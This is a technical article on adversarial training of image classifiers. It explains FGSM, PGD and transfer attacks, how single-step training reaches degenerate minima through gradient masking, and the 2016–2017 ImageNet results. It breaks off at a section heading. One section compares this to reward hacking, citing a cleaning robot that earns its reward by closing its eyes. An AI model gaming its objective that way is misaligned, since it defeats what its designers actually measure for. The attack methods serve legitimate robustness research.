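# Why adversarial training on a model's own gradients can fail against attacks from other models

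## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two kinds of attacker

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. Most research on it concerns image recognition, where a neural network takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a change a person would hardly notice could make a network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Adversarial training generates such pictures during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Some versions of the method work much better than others, and in one recurring failure, the network withstands the attack it trained on but still mislabels pictures altered using a different network.

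The definition must limit the change, since anyone can fool a classifier by painting over the picture. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single input value. A colour image stores three values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8. An adversarial example is then an input that differs from the original by no more than this budget and that the model misclassifies. Researchers often use a budget of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the handwritten digits in MNIST, 8/255 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and up to 16/255 for the full-sized photographs in ImageNet.

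The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. The input gradient measures how quickly the loss rises or falls as each input value increases slightly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter with an argument about linear models, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, every weight has size 0.1, and ε is 0.03. Changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum will raise it by 0.03 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.1. The aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands of them.

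### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, written θ, to lower its average loss on the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the adversarial version as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad M(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

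Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, L the loss, M the highest loss that any allowed perturbation causes, and 𝔼 the average over the data 𝒟. The condition under "max" keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. The inner maximization searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization changes θ to lower the loss at that perturbation.

For each batch of pictures, the training program runs an attack against the current network, computes the loss on the altered pictures and updates the parameters. It runs a new attack for the next batch because the update has changed the network. Many versions also train on some clean pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, replaced 16 of the 32 pictures in each batch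 with adversarial versions.

The min-max form is attractive because it provides a guarantee. If the inner maximum is small enough for a given picture, no perturbation within the budget fools the network on that picture, whatever method an attacker uses. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum, and a deep network's loss is too irregular a function of its input for training to find that maximum reliably. Training instead uses an attack to approximate it, and the loss the attack finds is always at or below the true maximum.

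The parameter update relies on the same approximation. Mądry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, under certain smoothness conditions, a step that lowers the loss at the inner maximizer also lowers the whole objective. Real networks violate those conditions, and attacks find only approximate maximizers, so Mądry and colleagues based their case for using the update on their training runs, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

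### Three attacks and what they cost

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. It treats the loss near x as if it were a straight slope. On a straight slope, the best move within the budget is to push every input value the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

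The least-likely-class variant, Step-LL, aims at a particular wrong answer. It takes the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, y<sub>LL</sub>, and moves the picture so as to lower the loss for that class:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation. They preferred Step-LL partly because it does not use the correct label.

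Both attacks need a single gradient computation. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the gradient step with a smaller step size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The symbol Π is a correction after each step that moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. PGD computes a new gradient at every point it reaches, so it can follow a curved loss surface. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point within the budget and trained with 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

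Each of those steps needs a gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the whole network, the same as an ordinary parameter update. If training perturbs every picture, each update therefore takes about two forward-backward passes with FGSM or Step-LL, eight with 7-step PGD and forty-one with 40-step PGD.

Szegedy and colleagues had found their adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer far too slow to run on every training image. FGSM made adversarial training practical, but even single-step training on ImageNet took Kurakin and colleagues 50 machines. They also tried multi-step examples and reported that these required a lot of computation without improving robustness. Two years later, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) described PGD training at ImageNet scale on 53 workers with a graphics processor each. Researchers used single-step attacks because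 computation was limited, and how well these attacks approximate the inner maximization depends on how close the loss is to linear across the whole range that ε allows.

### What the attacker may know

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the type of attacker. The basic types are white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters, and black-box attackers, who do not. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) formally divided black-box attackers further by whether they can query the model.

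The white-box attacker knows the training procedure, the architecture, the training data, the random choices made during training and the final parameters. It can run FGSM or PGD directly on the target.

The non-interactive black-box attacker knows the target model's training procedure and architecture, and can draw fresh data from the same distribution. The attacker does not know the model's parameters or the random choices that led to them, and cannot query the model. This leaves a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a local network, the source model, computes perturbations on it with white-box methods and applies the altered pictures to the target model. Because the attacker knows the training procedure, including any defence in it, keeping the defence secret does not count as protection. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues made this attacker slightly stronger than the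 definition requires by training the source model on the same data as the target.

The interactive black-box attacker may also submit chosen inputs to the target, see the labels it returns and adapt later queries to them. Some systems also return a score for every class. An attacker can then estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change, without access to the model's parameters. A recent survey, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), uses essentially the same scheme and divides query attacks into score-based and decision-based ones. Which attacker is realistic depends on the deployment. Someone who wants to mislead a self-driving car, for instance, may have no way to query its vision system.

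### Why perturbations transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found early on that different networks share some weaknesses, which makes transfer attacks possible. They perturbed MNIST digits until a network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassified every one. A second network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of the same perturbed digits, although random noise of greater average size caused it no errors. Adversarial examples also carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

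Adversarial examples also transfer between larger networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet pictures that five well-known networks all classified correctly and perturbed them using one of the networks, ResNet-152. VGG-16, another of the five, classified only 19% of the perturbed pictures correctly. The changes were fairly large, averaging about 23 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. Their adversarial pictures also fooled Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and set of labels the researchers did not know.

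An attack's success rate on its source model is a poor predictor of how well it transfers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ε at 16/255, an iterated form of FGSM fooled its source, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of pictures but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. Plain FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. More recent methods do well on both models. One method, which averages gradients over several nearby points and carries momentum from step to step, reached 100% on the source and 84.7% on VGG-16, making it a much harder test than the transfer attacks of 2016.

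Goodfellow and colleagues based the first explanation of transfer on the linear argument. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble one underlying linear classifier, so they have similar weights and are vulnerable to similar perturbations aligned with those weights. Results from small models on MNIST partly supported this. On ImageNet, however, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular, which is hard to reconcile with similar weights. The networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the predicted label changes, still lined up well.

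Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close two models' decision boundaries are. They used straight-line distance across all pixels instead of a per-pixel budget. For two ordinary MNIST networks, a picture had to move 1.64 units on average in the adversarial direction to cross the source model's boundary, and the target model's boundary was 0.32 units from it. The attack moved pictures by 5 units, far enough to cross both. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap widened to 0.63 units, still much too small to stop the attack.

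Perturbations transfer between separately trained networks because the networks have similar decision boundaries. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced this similarity to the data. Images contain what the paper calls non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so different networks learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses a shared feature misleads them all.

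In their main experiment, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. Yet a fresh network trained on it reached 43.7% accuracy on unmodified test pictures, compared with 10% for random guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for real classification. In a related test, the source network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from such a set, as the theory predicts.

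*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later argued that the fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones, which would make them less strange than they seem. Transfer is not inevitable, however. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples may have other causes. Shared features and close boundaries are compatible explanations, and together they account for most experimental findings.

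### The learner's part in both halves

A transferred perturbation obeys the same budget as one computed on the target, so the inner maximization already includes it as a candidate. A network whose true inner maximum is small will therefore withstand it without having trained on transferred perturbations. If a transferred perturbation fools the network on an image that its own training attack left correctly classified, the training attack failed to find the maximum.

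Adversarial training can fail because it computes its attacks from the gradients of the network being trained. The parameters θ affect the objective twice, because they determine both how the network labels an altered picture and which altered picture the attack produces. In their paper on ensemble training, Tramèr and colleagues identified this double influence as what allows a degenerate solution, in which the loss is low because the attack has become weak. Training can reach this solution without anticipating how the attack will react to new parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out that an FGSM-based update cannot anticipate this reaction, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, but the attack still changes with the parameters. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a network is robust, since a network whose gradients mislead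 the attack will also have a low loss.

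## How a model can lower its training loss by weakening its attacker

Single-step adversarial training replaces the inner maximization with the output of one gradient step. When the attack is FGSM, training solves this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,x^{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x<sup>FGSM</sup>(θ) is the altered picture that FGSM computes from a network with parameters θ. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can bring this loss close to zero in at least two very different ways. One is to become robust:

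$$L\big(\theta^*,\,x^{\text{FGSM}},\,y\big)\;\approx\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\;0$$

FGSM then comes close to the true maximum, and even the maximum is harmless. The other solution satisfies a different condition, in which ≪ means "much smaller than":

$$L\big(\theta^*,\,x^{\text{FGSM}},\,y\big)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

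Harmful perturbations still exist within the budget, but FGSM misses them because its straight-line approximation of the loss is poor. This is called the degenerate solution, or degenerate minimum. The training loss includes only the left-hand side of each condition.

A model can reach a degenerate minimum only if it can bend its loss surface. Logistic regression cannot, because it passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed S-shaped function. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly for logistic regression, so such a model can lower its FGSM loss only by becoming harder to fool. A deep network can also lower it by bending its loss surface around the training pictures.

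Tramèr and colleagues found that single-step adversarial examples computed on adversarially trained networks were easier for undefended networks to classify too, so training had weakened the attack itself. Overfitting, in which the network memorizes what FGSM perturbations look like, would not explain this result, because the perturbations would stay as harmful as before to any network that had not trained on them.

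### A worked example

A hypothetical model that takes a single number as input illustrates the mechanism. The model computes a score f(x) and assigns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The only training input is x = 0, its correct label is +1, and ε is 1, so an attacker may move the input anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−f</sup>), which is small when the score is large and positive.

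The plain model is f(x) = 1 + 2x. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the loss is 0.313. The score falls as x decreases, so FGSM moves the input to x = −1. The score there is −1, so the model gives the wrong label, and the loss is 1.313, the highest in the budget.

Now add a small kink around the training input:

$$f(x) = 1 + 2x - 4\cdot\mathrm{clip}(x,\,-0.1,\,0.1)$$

The clip function returns x itself between −0.1 and 0.1, and the nearer of those limits everywhere else. Inside this band the score is 1 − 2x, so its slope is −2. Outside the band the slope is 2, as before. The score at x = 0 is still 1. FGSM uses only the slope at that point, so it now moves the input to x = +1, where the score is 2.6 and the loss is 0.072. At x = −1 the score is −0.6 and the loss is 1.038. The model still gives the wrong label to every input below −0.7.

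The table adds two flat models for comparison. Their slope is zero, so FGSM leaves the input where it is.

| Model | Score | Where FGSM ends | Training loss | Highest loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 + 2x | −1 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| Kinked | 1 + 2x − 4·clip(x, −0.1, 0.1) | +1 | 0.072 | 1.038 |
| Flat, low score | 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Flat, high score | 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

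The kink cuts the training loss by about 95% but the worst-case loss by only about 21%. The supposed adversarial example now has a lower loss than the unmodified input, whose loss is 0.313. It is also easy for the plain model, whose loss at x = +1 is 0.049. The evidence against simple overfitting shows the same pattern on a larger scale.

The flat model with a score of 1 labels every point in the budget correctly, yet its training loss is more than four times that of the kinked model. A flat model with a score of 3 has a slightly lower training loss than the kinked model, but a steeper kink reverses the order. For example, a model with the score 1 + 10x − 20·clip(x, −0.1, 0.1) has a training loss of about 0.0001, but its loss at x = −1 is 7.0. Raising the flat model's score can also bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so minimizing the training loss does not reliably favor the robust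 solution.

Gradient descent can produce the kink even though each update only reduces the current loss. We can replace the 4 in the formula with an adjustable number k, starting at zero, and hold everything else fixed. At first FGSM still moves the input to x = −1. A larger k raises the score there slightly, so each update increases k. When k passes 2, the slope at x = 0 changes sign, FGSM switches to x = +1, and the training loss drops at once from 1.171 to 0.059. Beyond that point the updates push k back down, but about twelve times more weakly. k therefore hovers around 2, and during most updates the attack moves the input in the wrong direction.

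In real networks, the attack also works at first. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD early in single-step training, but that a large gap opened later. The fall in training loss may be smaller than in the example, though. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found almost the same training loss at robust weights and at weights that had lost most of their robustness, which suggests drift at nearly constant training loss more than a steep descent.

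### Other attacks on the kinked model

An attacker without access to the kinked model can compute a perturbation on the plain one. That perturbation moves the input to x = −1, where the kinked model gives the wrong label. The transfer attack succeeds because the plain model's slope still points towards the region where both models fail.

Taking more gradient steps on the kinked model does not necessarily help the attacker. If the attacker takes two steps of size 0.5, the first moves the input from x = 0 to x = 0.5. The slope there is the normal one, so the second moves the input back to 0, where the label is correct. Further steps of the same size repeat the cycle. Much smaller steps from x = 0 lead to a local peak at x = 0.1, where the loss is only 0.371 and the label is still correct.

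A random first step works better. Suppose the attacker moves the input by 0.5 in a random direction, then takes one gradient step of 0.5. If the random step goes left, the gradient at x = −0.5 points further left and the input ends at −1, where the attack succeeds. If it goes right, the gradient step returns the input to 0. The attack succeeds half the time, so ten independent attempts would all fail only about once in a thousand. Tramèr and colleagues built their randomized single-step attack on this idea, and it was stronger than two gradient steps against one of their adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

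Since the two-step attack fails here, training against it would not reliably remove the kink either. Any training attack computed from the learner's own gradients permits some degenerate solution, although a stronger attack makes one harder to find. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* that multi-step training on MNIST does reach one, but their evidence does not fully support this. Their new attack reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to zero, but its perturbations were limited by straight-line distance, while the network had trained with a limit on each pixel. Under the limit used in training, accuracy was 91.3% against the new attack and 92.5% against PGD. They saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10.

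### Adding a perturbation the learner cannot redirect

Suppose the training loss is instead the average of two terms. One is the loss at the point FGSM finds on the current model, as before. The other is the loss at x = −1, the point FGSM found on the plain model. This second point stays fixed throughout training.

The kink cannot redirect the second attack. It does lower the loss at x = −1 from 1.313 to 1.038, because it raises the score there by 0.4. This improvement is real but small, and the model still misclassifies the point. The average loss is now 0.555 for the kinked model and 0.049 for the flat model with a score of 3. The gap between them has grown from 0.023 to about 0.5, and the steeper kink does far worse. To bring the second term near zero, the model must raise the score at x = −1 until it classifies that point correctly and with confidence.

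Tramèr and colleagues gave this reason for training on perturbations from fixed, separately trained networks: the learner cannot influence how strong those perturbations are.

However, a fixed perturbation protects only the points it reaches. If the kink runs from −0.6 to 0.6 instead of from −0.1 to 0.1, FGSM moves the input to x = +1, and the model classifies both that point and x = −1 correctly. Both training attacks therefore fail, but neither tests the region between 0.5 and 0.7, where the score is negative.

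### The comparison with reward hacking

Tramèr and colleagues related the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. They took the idea from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and can earn the reward by closing its eyes. In adversarial training, the designer wants a low loss at the worst perturbation, but the program measures the loss at whichever perturbation the attack returns.

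The parallel also holds under a stricter definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true objective. Moving from the flat model with a score of 1 to the kinked model fits this definition, because the training loss (the proxy) falls from 0.313 to 0.072 while the worst-case loss (the true objective) rises from 0.313 to 1.038.

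One of the remedies in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also resembles the fixed perturbation. Where a system can influence its own reward function, designers can train that function in advance and then freeze it. However, a frozen function cannot improve afterwards, which may create new weaknesses. Fixed perturbations have the same drawback, as the wider kink showed, because they do not adapt when the model develops new weak points.

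### Gradient masking

The kinked model is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's local gradients do not show where its loss is high. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example and so provides no gradient to follow. An attacker can still attack such a model by training a smooth substitute and transferring perturbations from it.

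*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines gradient masking more broadly, to include gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed. Its simplest case rounds every input value to one of 255 levels per unit before the network processes it. The network behaves almost exactly as before and is just as easy to fool. But the rounded value changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient attack no direction to follow.

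The kink can arise from training alone, without a design choice like rounding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from how a defence is built. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on such masking, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Masking that emerges during adversarial training is harder to spot in the code because the network is an ordinary differentiable one.

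Attack results can still reveal that a model has weakened its attacker. Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs, and the kinked model shows most of them. Attacks transferred from other models succeed where attacks using the model's own gradient fail. A larger budget does not help FGSM, which only moves the input further to the right. Random guessing also works, since 15% of the points within the budget are misclassified and thirty guesses would almost certainly hit one. Random guessing is a much less sensitive test for photographs, where harmful directions can be a tiny fraction of all directions.

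*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) measures the cause directly with the linearization error, which compares the loss at a nearby point with the value a straight-line extrapolation predicts. This requires no particular attack or estimate of the true maximum. The same comparison can use the toy model's score. Extrapolating from x = 0 predicts a score of 3 for the kinked model at x = −1, but the actual score is −0.6. The prediction is exact for the plain model, which is not robust either. The linearization error therefore indicates how far to trust a single-step attack, but by itself it is weak evidence about robustness.

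### Why no attack can go below the worst case

Comparing attacks on the same model requires one inequality. Let h(x) be the label a model gives to picture x, and let A be any procedure that returns an altered picture within the budget. Then:

$$\Pr\big[h(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;\Pr\big[h(A(x))=y\big]$$

The left side is the true worst-case accuracy, and the right side is the accuracy under attack A. If a picture x counts towards the left side, the model labels every allowed version of it correctly. A(x) is one of those versions, so x also counts towards the right side. Therefore, no attack within the budget can push accuracy below the worst-case value.

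The proof makes no assumption about how A works, so A may follow the target's gradients, use another network's gradients or guess at random. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the true maximum loss minus the loss the attack finds. The kinked model's obscurity to FGSM is 1.038 − 0.072 = 0.966, and the plain model's is zero. For a real network, a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity.

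If a transfer attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack with the same budget, the white-box attack was therefore weak. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports an early example on MNIST, where the target was trained on FGSM examples with ε at 0.15. At a test budget of 0.3, FGSM computed on the target succeeded on 10.12% of digits, while FGSM computed on a substitute succeeded on 38.54%. The white-box attack must have missed working perturbations for at least 28% of the digits. Because the test budget was twice the training budget, the result does not show that training failed to protect against perturbations of the size used in training. When the target was trained with ε at 0.3, both attacks succeeded on less than 1.5% of digits.

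An attacker with white-box access can also run transfer attacks, so is never worse off than a black-box attacker. A particular white-box method, however, can succeed less often than a transfer attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore advises researchers to check that transfer attacks succeed less often than white-box ones, and to compare attacks on each picture as well as on average. Counting a picture as robust only if it withstands every attack tried gives the tightest estimate those attacks allow, though the true figure may still be lower.

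A model that withstands every perturbation within a given budget also withstands transfer attacks within that budget. Experiments suggest that training against strong but imperfect attacks helps too. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani (2024) found that models trained to withstand strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better.

A model that withstands transferred attacks can still fail against attacks that use its own gradients. Uesato and colleagues tested an ImageNet defence that uses a second network to clean each picture before classification. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the defence kept 75% accuracy against perturbations transferred from the undefended classifier. PGD run on the cleaning network and classifier together reduced its accuracy to 0%.

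## The 2016 and 2017 ImageNet models that resisted only their own attacks

The paper that introduced FGSM already showed a small sign of this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε at 0.25. An undefended network of the same kind misclassified 89.4% of such examples, while the trained network misclassified only 17.9% of those computed on itself. When the examples were computed on the undefended network instead, the trained network's error rate was slightly higher, at 19.6%.

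Because both attacks had the same budget, the gap of 1.7 percentage points means that FGSM missed a working perturbation on at least 170 of the 10,000 test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, though they correctly presented the 19.6% as a sign of greater robustness. The gap was small and came from a single pair of networks, but it was much larger on ImageNet.

### Single-step training on ImageNet

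Kurakin and colleagues extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time, for about 150,000 updates. The first 10,000 updates used only clean pictures. After that, half the pictures in each batch were adversarial, but each counted 0.3 times as much as a clean one, so together they made up about 23% of the weight in the loss.

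Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained with a single fixed ε became robust only at that ε. This looks more important in hindsight, because a network that was truly robust at an ε of 16 would also be robust at 8. Every perturbation that fits within the smaller budget also fits within the larger one. They solved the practical problem by drawing a new ε for each picture, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, with small values the most common.

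The final network, trained on Step-LL, classified 77.6% of clean pictures correctly, against 78.4% for an undefended network. The table gives the accuracy of both networks under attack. Iter-LL repeats the Step-LL step, and the basic iterative method repeats the FGSM step. Both iterative attacks change each pixel value by 1 per step and take 20 steps when ε is 16.

| Attack on the network itself | Undefended, ε = 2 | Trained, ε = 2 | Undefended, ε = 16 | Trained, ε = 16 |
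|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 30.8% | 73.5% | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iter-LL | 23.3% | 29.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 30.0% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training removed most of the damage from Step-LL attacks. It also protected against every other single-step attack tested, and in networks with twice as many filters per layer, accuracy under single-step attack nearly equalled accuracy on clean images. Training gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks, and the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one under the basic iterative method.

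Kurakin and colleagues reported this weakness. It means that at ε = 16, Step-LL missed a working perturbation on roughly 72% of pictures, so the training attack fell far short of the inner maximum. It was still unclear whether anyone without the network's parameters could exploit this.

### Label leaking

Before settling on Step-LL, Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on ordinary FGSM examples. The network was suspiciously accurate on FGSM pictures with ε at 8, classifying 88.7% of them correctly, compared with 76.6% of clean pictures.

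They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation in one simple, predictable operation, so a network can learn to recognize the resulting pattern and infer the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked when the network classifies a picture correctly after an attack that used the true label, but wrongly after a corresponding attack that did not. The effect disappeared with Step-LL, which never uses the true label, and with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

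"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also reports label leaking in the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, but on no more than 79 of the 10,000 test digits. For most perturbation sizes, the attack caused more errors than leaking corrected, so nobody had noticed the leaking.

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) later isolated the effect on CIFAR-10, using a network that had lost its robustness to multi-step attacks during FGSM training at ε = 16/255. They assigned each picture a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation as if that label were correct. FGSM pushes a picture away from the label it is given, so a normal network should return the random label less than 10% of the time. This network returned it more than 90% of the time, so its answer depended mainly on the perturbation and hardly at all on the picture.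 With ε at 8/255, the rate peaked at only about 40%, so a smaller perturbation seems to carry a weaker signal.

Label leaking also results from coupling, because training can lead to a pattern that the network both produces and recognizes. It differs from the kink in the worked example, where the perturbation carried no information about the label and went in the wrong direction. Label leaking is also unlikely to explain the final ImageNet network's weakness. That network trained on Step-LL and showed no sign of leaking, since its accuracy on Step-LL images stayed below its accuracy on clean images.

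### The argument for black-box robustness

Kurakin and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer between four undefended networks: two Inception v3 models trained from different random starting points, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They used 1,000 images and set ε to 16.

FGSM produced error rates of 62–70% on the network that supplied the gradients and 45–55% on the others. Iter-LL, a multi-step attack, produced 99–100% on the source network but 27–35% on the others. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the transferred Iter-LL perturbations added few errors. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that multi-step attacks overfit to the source network's parameters. They concluded that this poor transfer gave their trained network "indirect robustness" against black-box attackers.

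Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

- **P1:** The trained network withstands single-step attacks.
- **P2:** Multi-step attacks do fool it, but they seldom transfer from one network to another.
- **Conclusion:** An attacker who has to rely on transfer will usually fail.

The evidence for P1 came from single-step attacks computed on the trained network itself. The conclusion also requires the premise that single-step perturbations from other networks do no more damage than the network's own. Kurakin and colleagues did not state this premise, and their transfer experiments could not test it because they included no adversarially trained network. The premise matters because their results had shown that single-step attacks transfer best, so a sensible black-box attacker would choose one.

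An attacker who can compute the target's own gradient has an advantage over one who can't only if that gradient is informative. The FGSM figures show this advantage for the four undefended networks. But adversarial training could lower the network's loss by making its gradient uninformative.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), published the same month, argued that transfer attacks can evade any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the underlying mistakes. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) wrote that adversarial training has this effect by accident, since transferred attacks often succeeded where direct ones failed. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* had been more hopeful, concluding from its MNIST results that masking was a problem of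 training with small perturbations and that training with larger ones prevented the black-box attack.

P2 has also weakened since 2016, because the newer multi-step attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues transfer much better than plain iterated FGSM. Adding momentum was enough to reduce overfitting to the source network. Kurakin and colleagues were probably right about why the multi-step attacks available in 2016 transferred badly, but the limitation was specific to those attacks. Even without the newer attacks, the argument fails because its unstated premise is false.

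### Testing the unstated premise

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, ran the missing test. They reused the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained and trained a second one, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. They added undefended versions of both and an undefended Inception v4, for a total of five networks. They computed Step-LL perturbations on each network for 10,000 test pictures, with ε at 16/256, and tested all five networks on each set of perturbed pictures.

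| Target network | Error on clean pictures | Error on its own perturbations | Error on perturbations from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

Undefended networks are, as expected, most vulnerable to their own perturbations. The order reverses for the adversarially trained networks. The trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of pictures carrying its own perturbations and 36.3% of pictures carrying perturbations from Inception v4. With 10,000 pictures, the sampling error on each figure is about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain a gap of nearly ten points.

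The adversarially trained Inception v3's own perturbations raised its error 4.6 points above its clean error, while those from Inception v4 raised it 14.3 points, about three times as much. For the trained Inception ResNet v2, the increases were 1.6 and 11.2 points, a sevenfold difference.

For Inception v3, adversarial training removed about 90% of the error added by the network's own perturbations, but only about 34% of the error added by perturbations from Inception v4. For Inception ResNet v2, the figures were about 95% and 39%. The training made both networks somewhat more robust, but testing them only with their own gradients greatly overstated the gain.

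The trained networks' perturbations were also weaker against other targets, which is evidence that training had weakened the attack itself. Inception v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on images perturbed using the undefended Inception v3, and 31.1% on images perturbed using the trained version. For the undefended Inception ResNet v2, the rates were 38.0% and 30.8%.

One result fits this pattern less well. Perturbations from the trained Inception ResNet v2 gave the trained Inception v3 an error rate of 35.9%, almost as high as those from Inception v4. In the other direction, the error rate was only 25.7%. So a perturbation that is nearly harmless to its own source, and weak against ordinary networks, can still cause errors in another adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues did not explain this. Perhaps the two networks distort their gradients in different places, so one network's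 gradient can reveal a weakness that the other's hides.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared standard and adversarially trained networks across 36 architectures and found that perturbations from the adversarially trained networks transferred significantly better. This suggests that the 2017 perturbations were weak because of the degenerate minimum, rather than as a general effect of training on adversarial examples.

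### Measuring the loss surface

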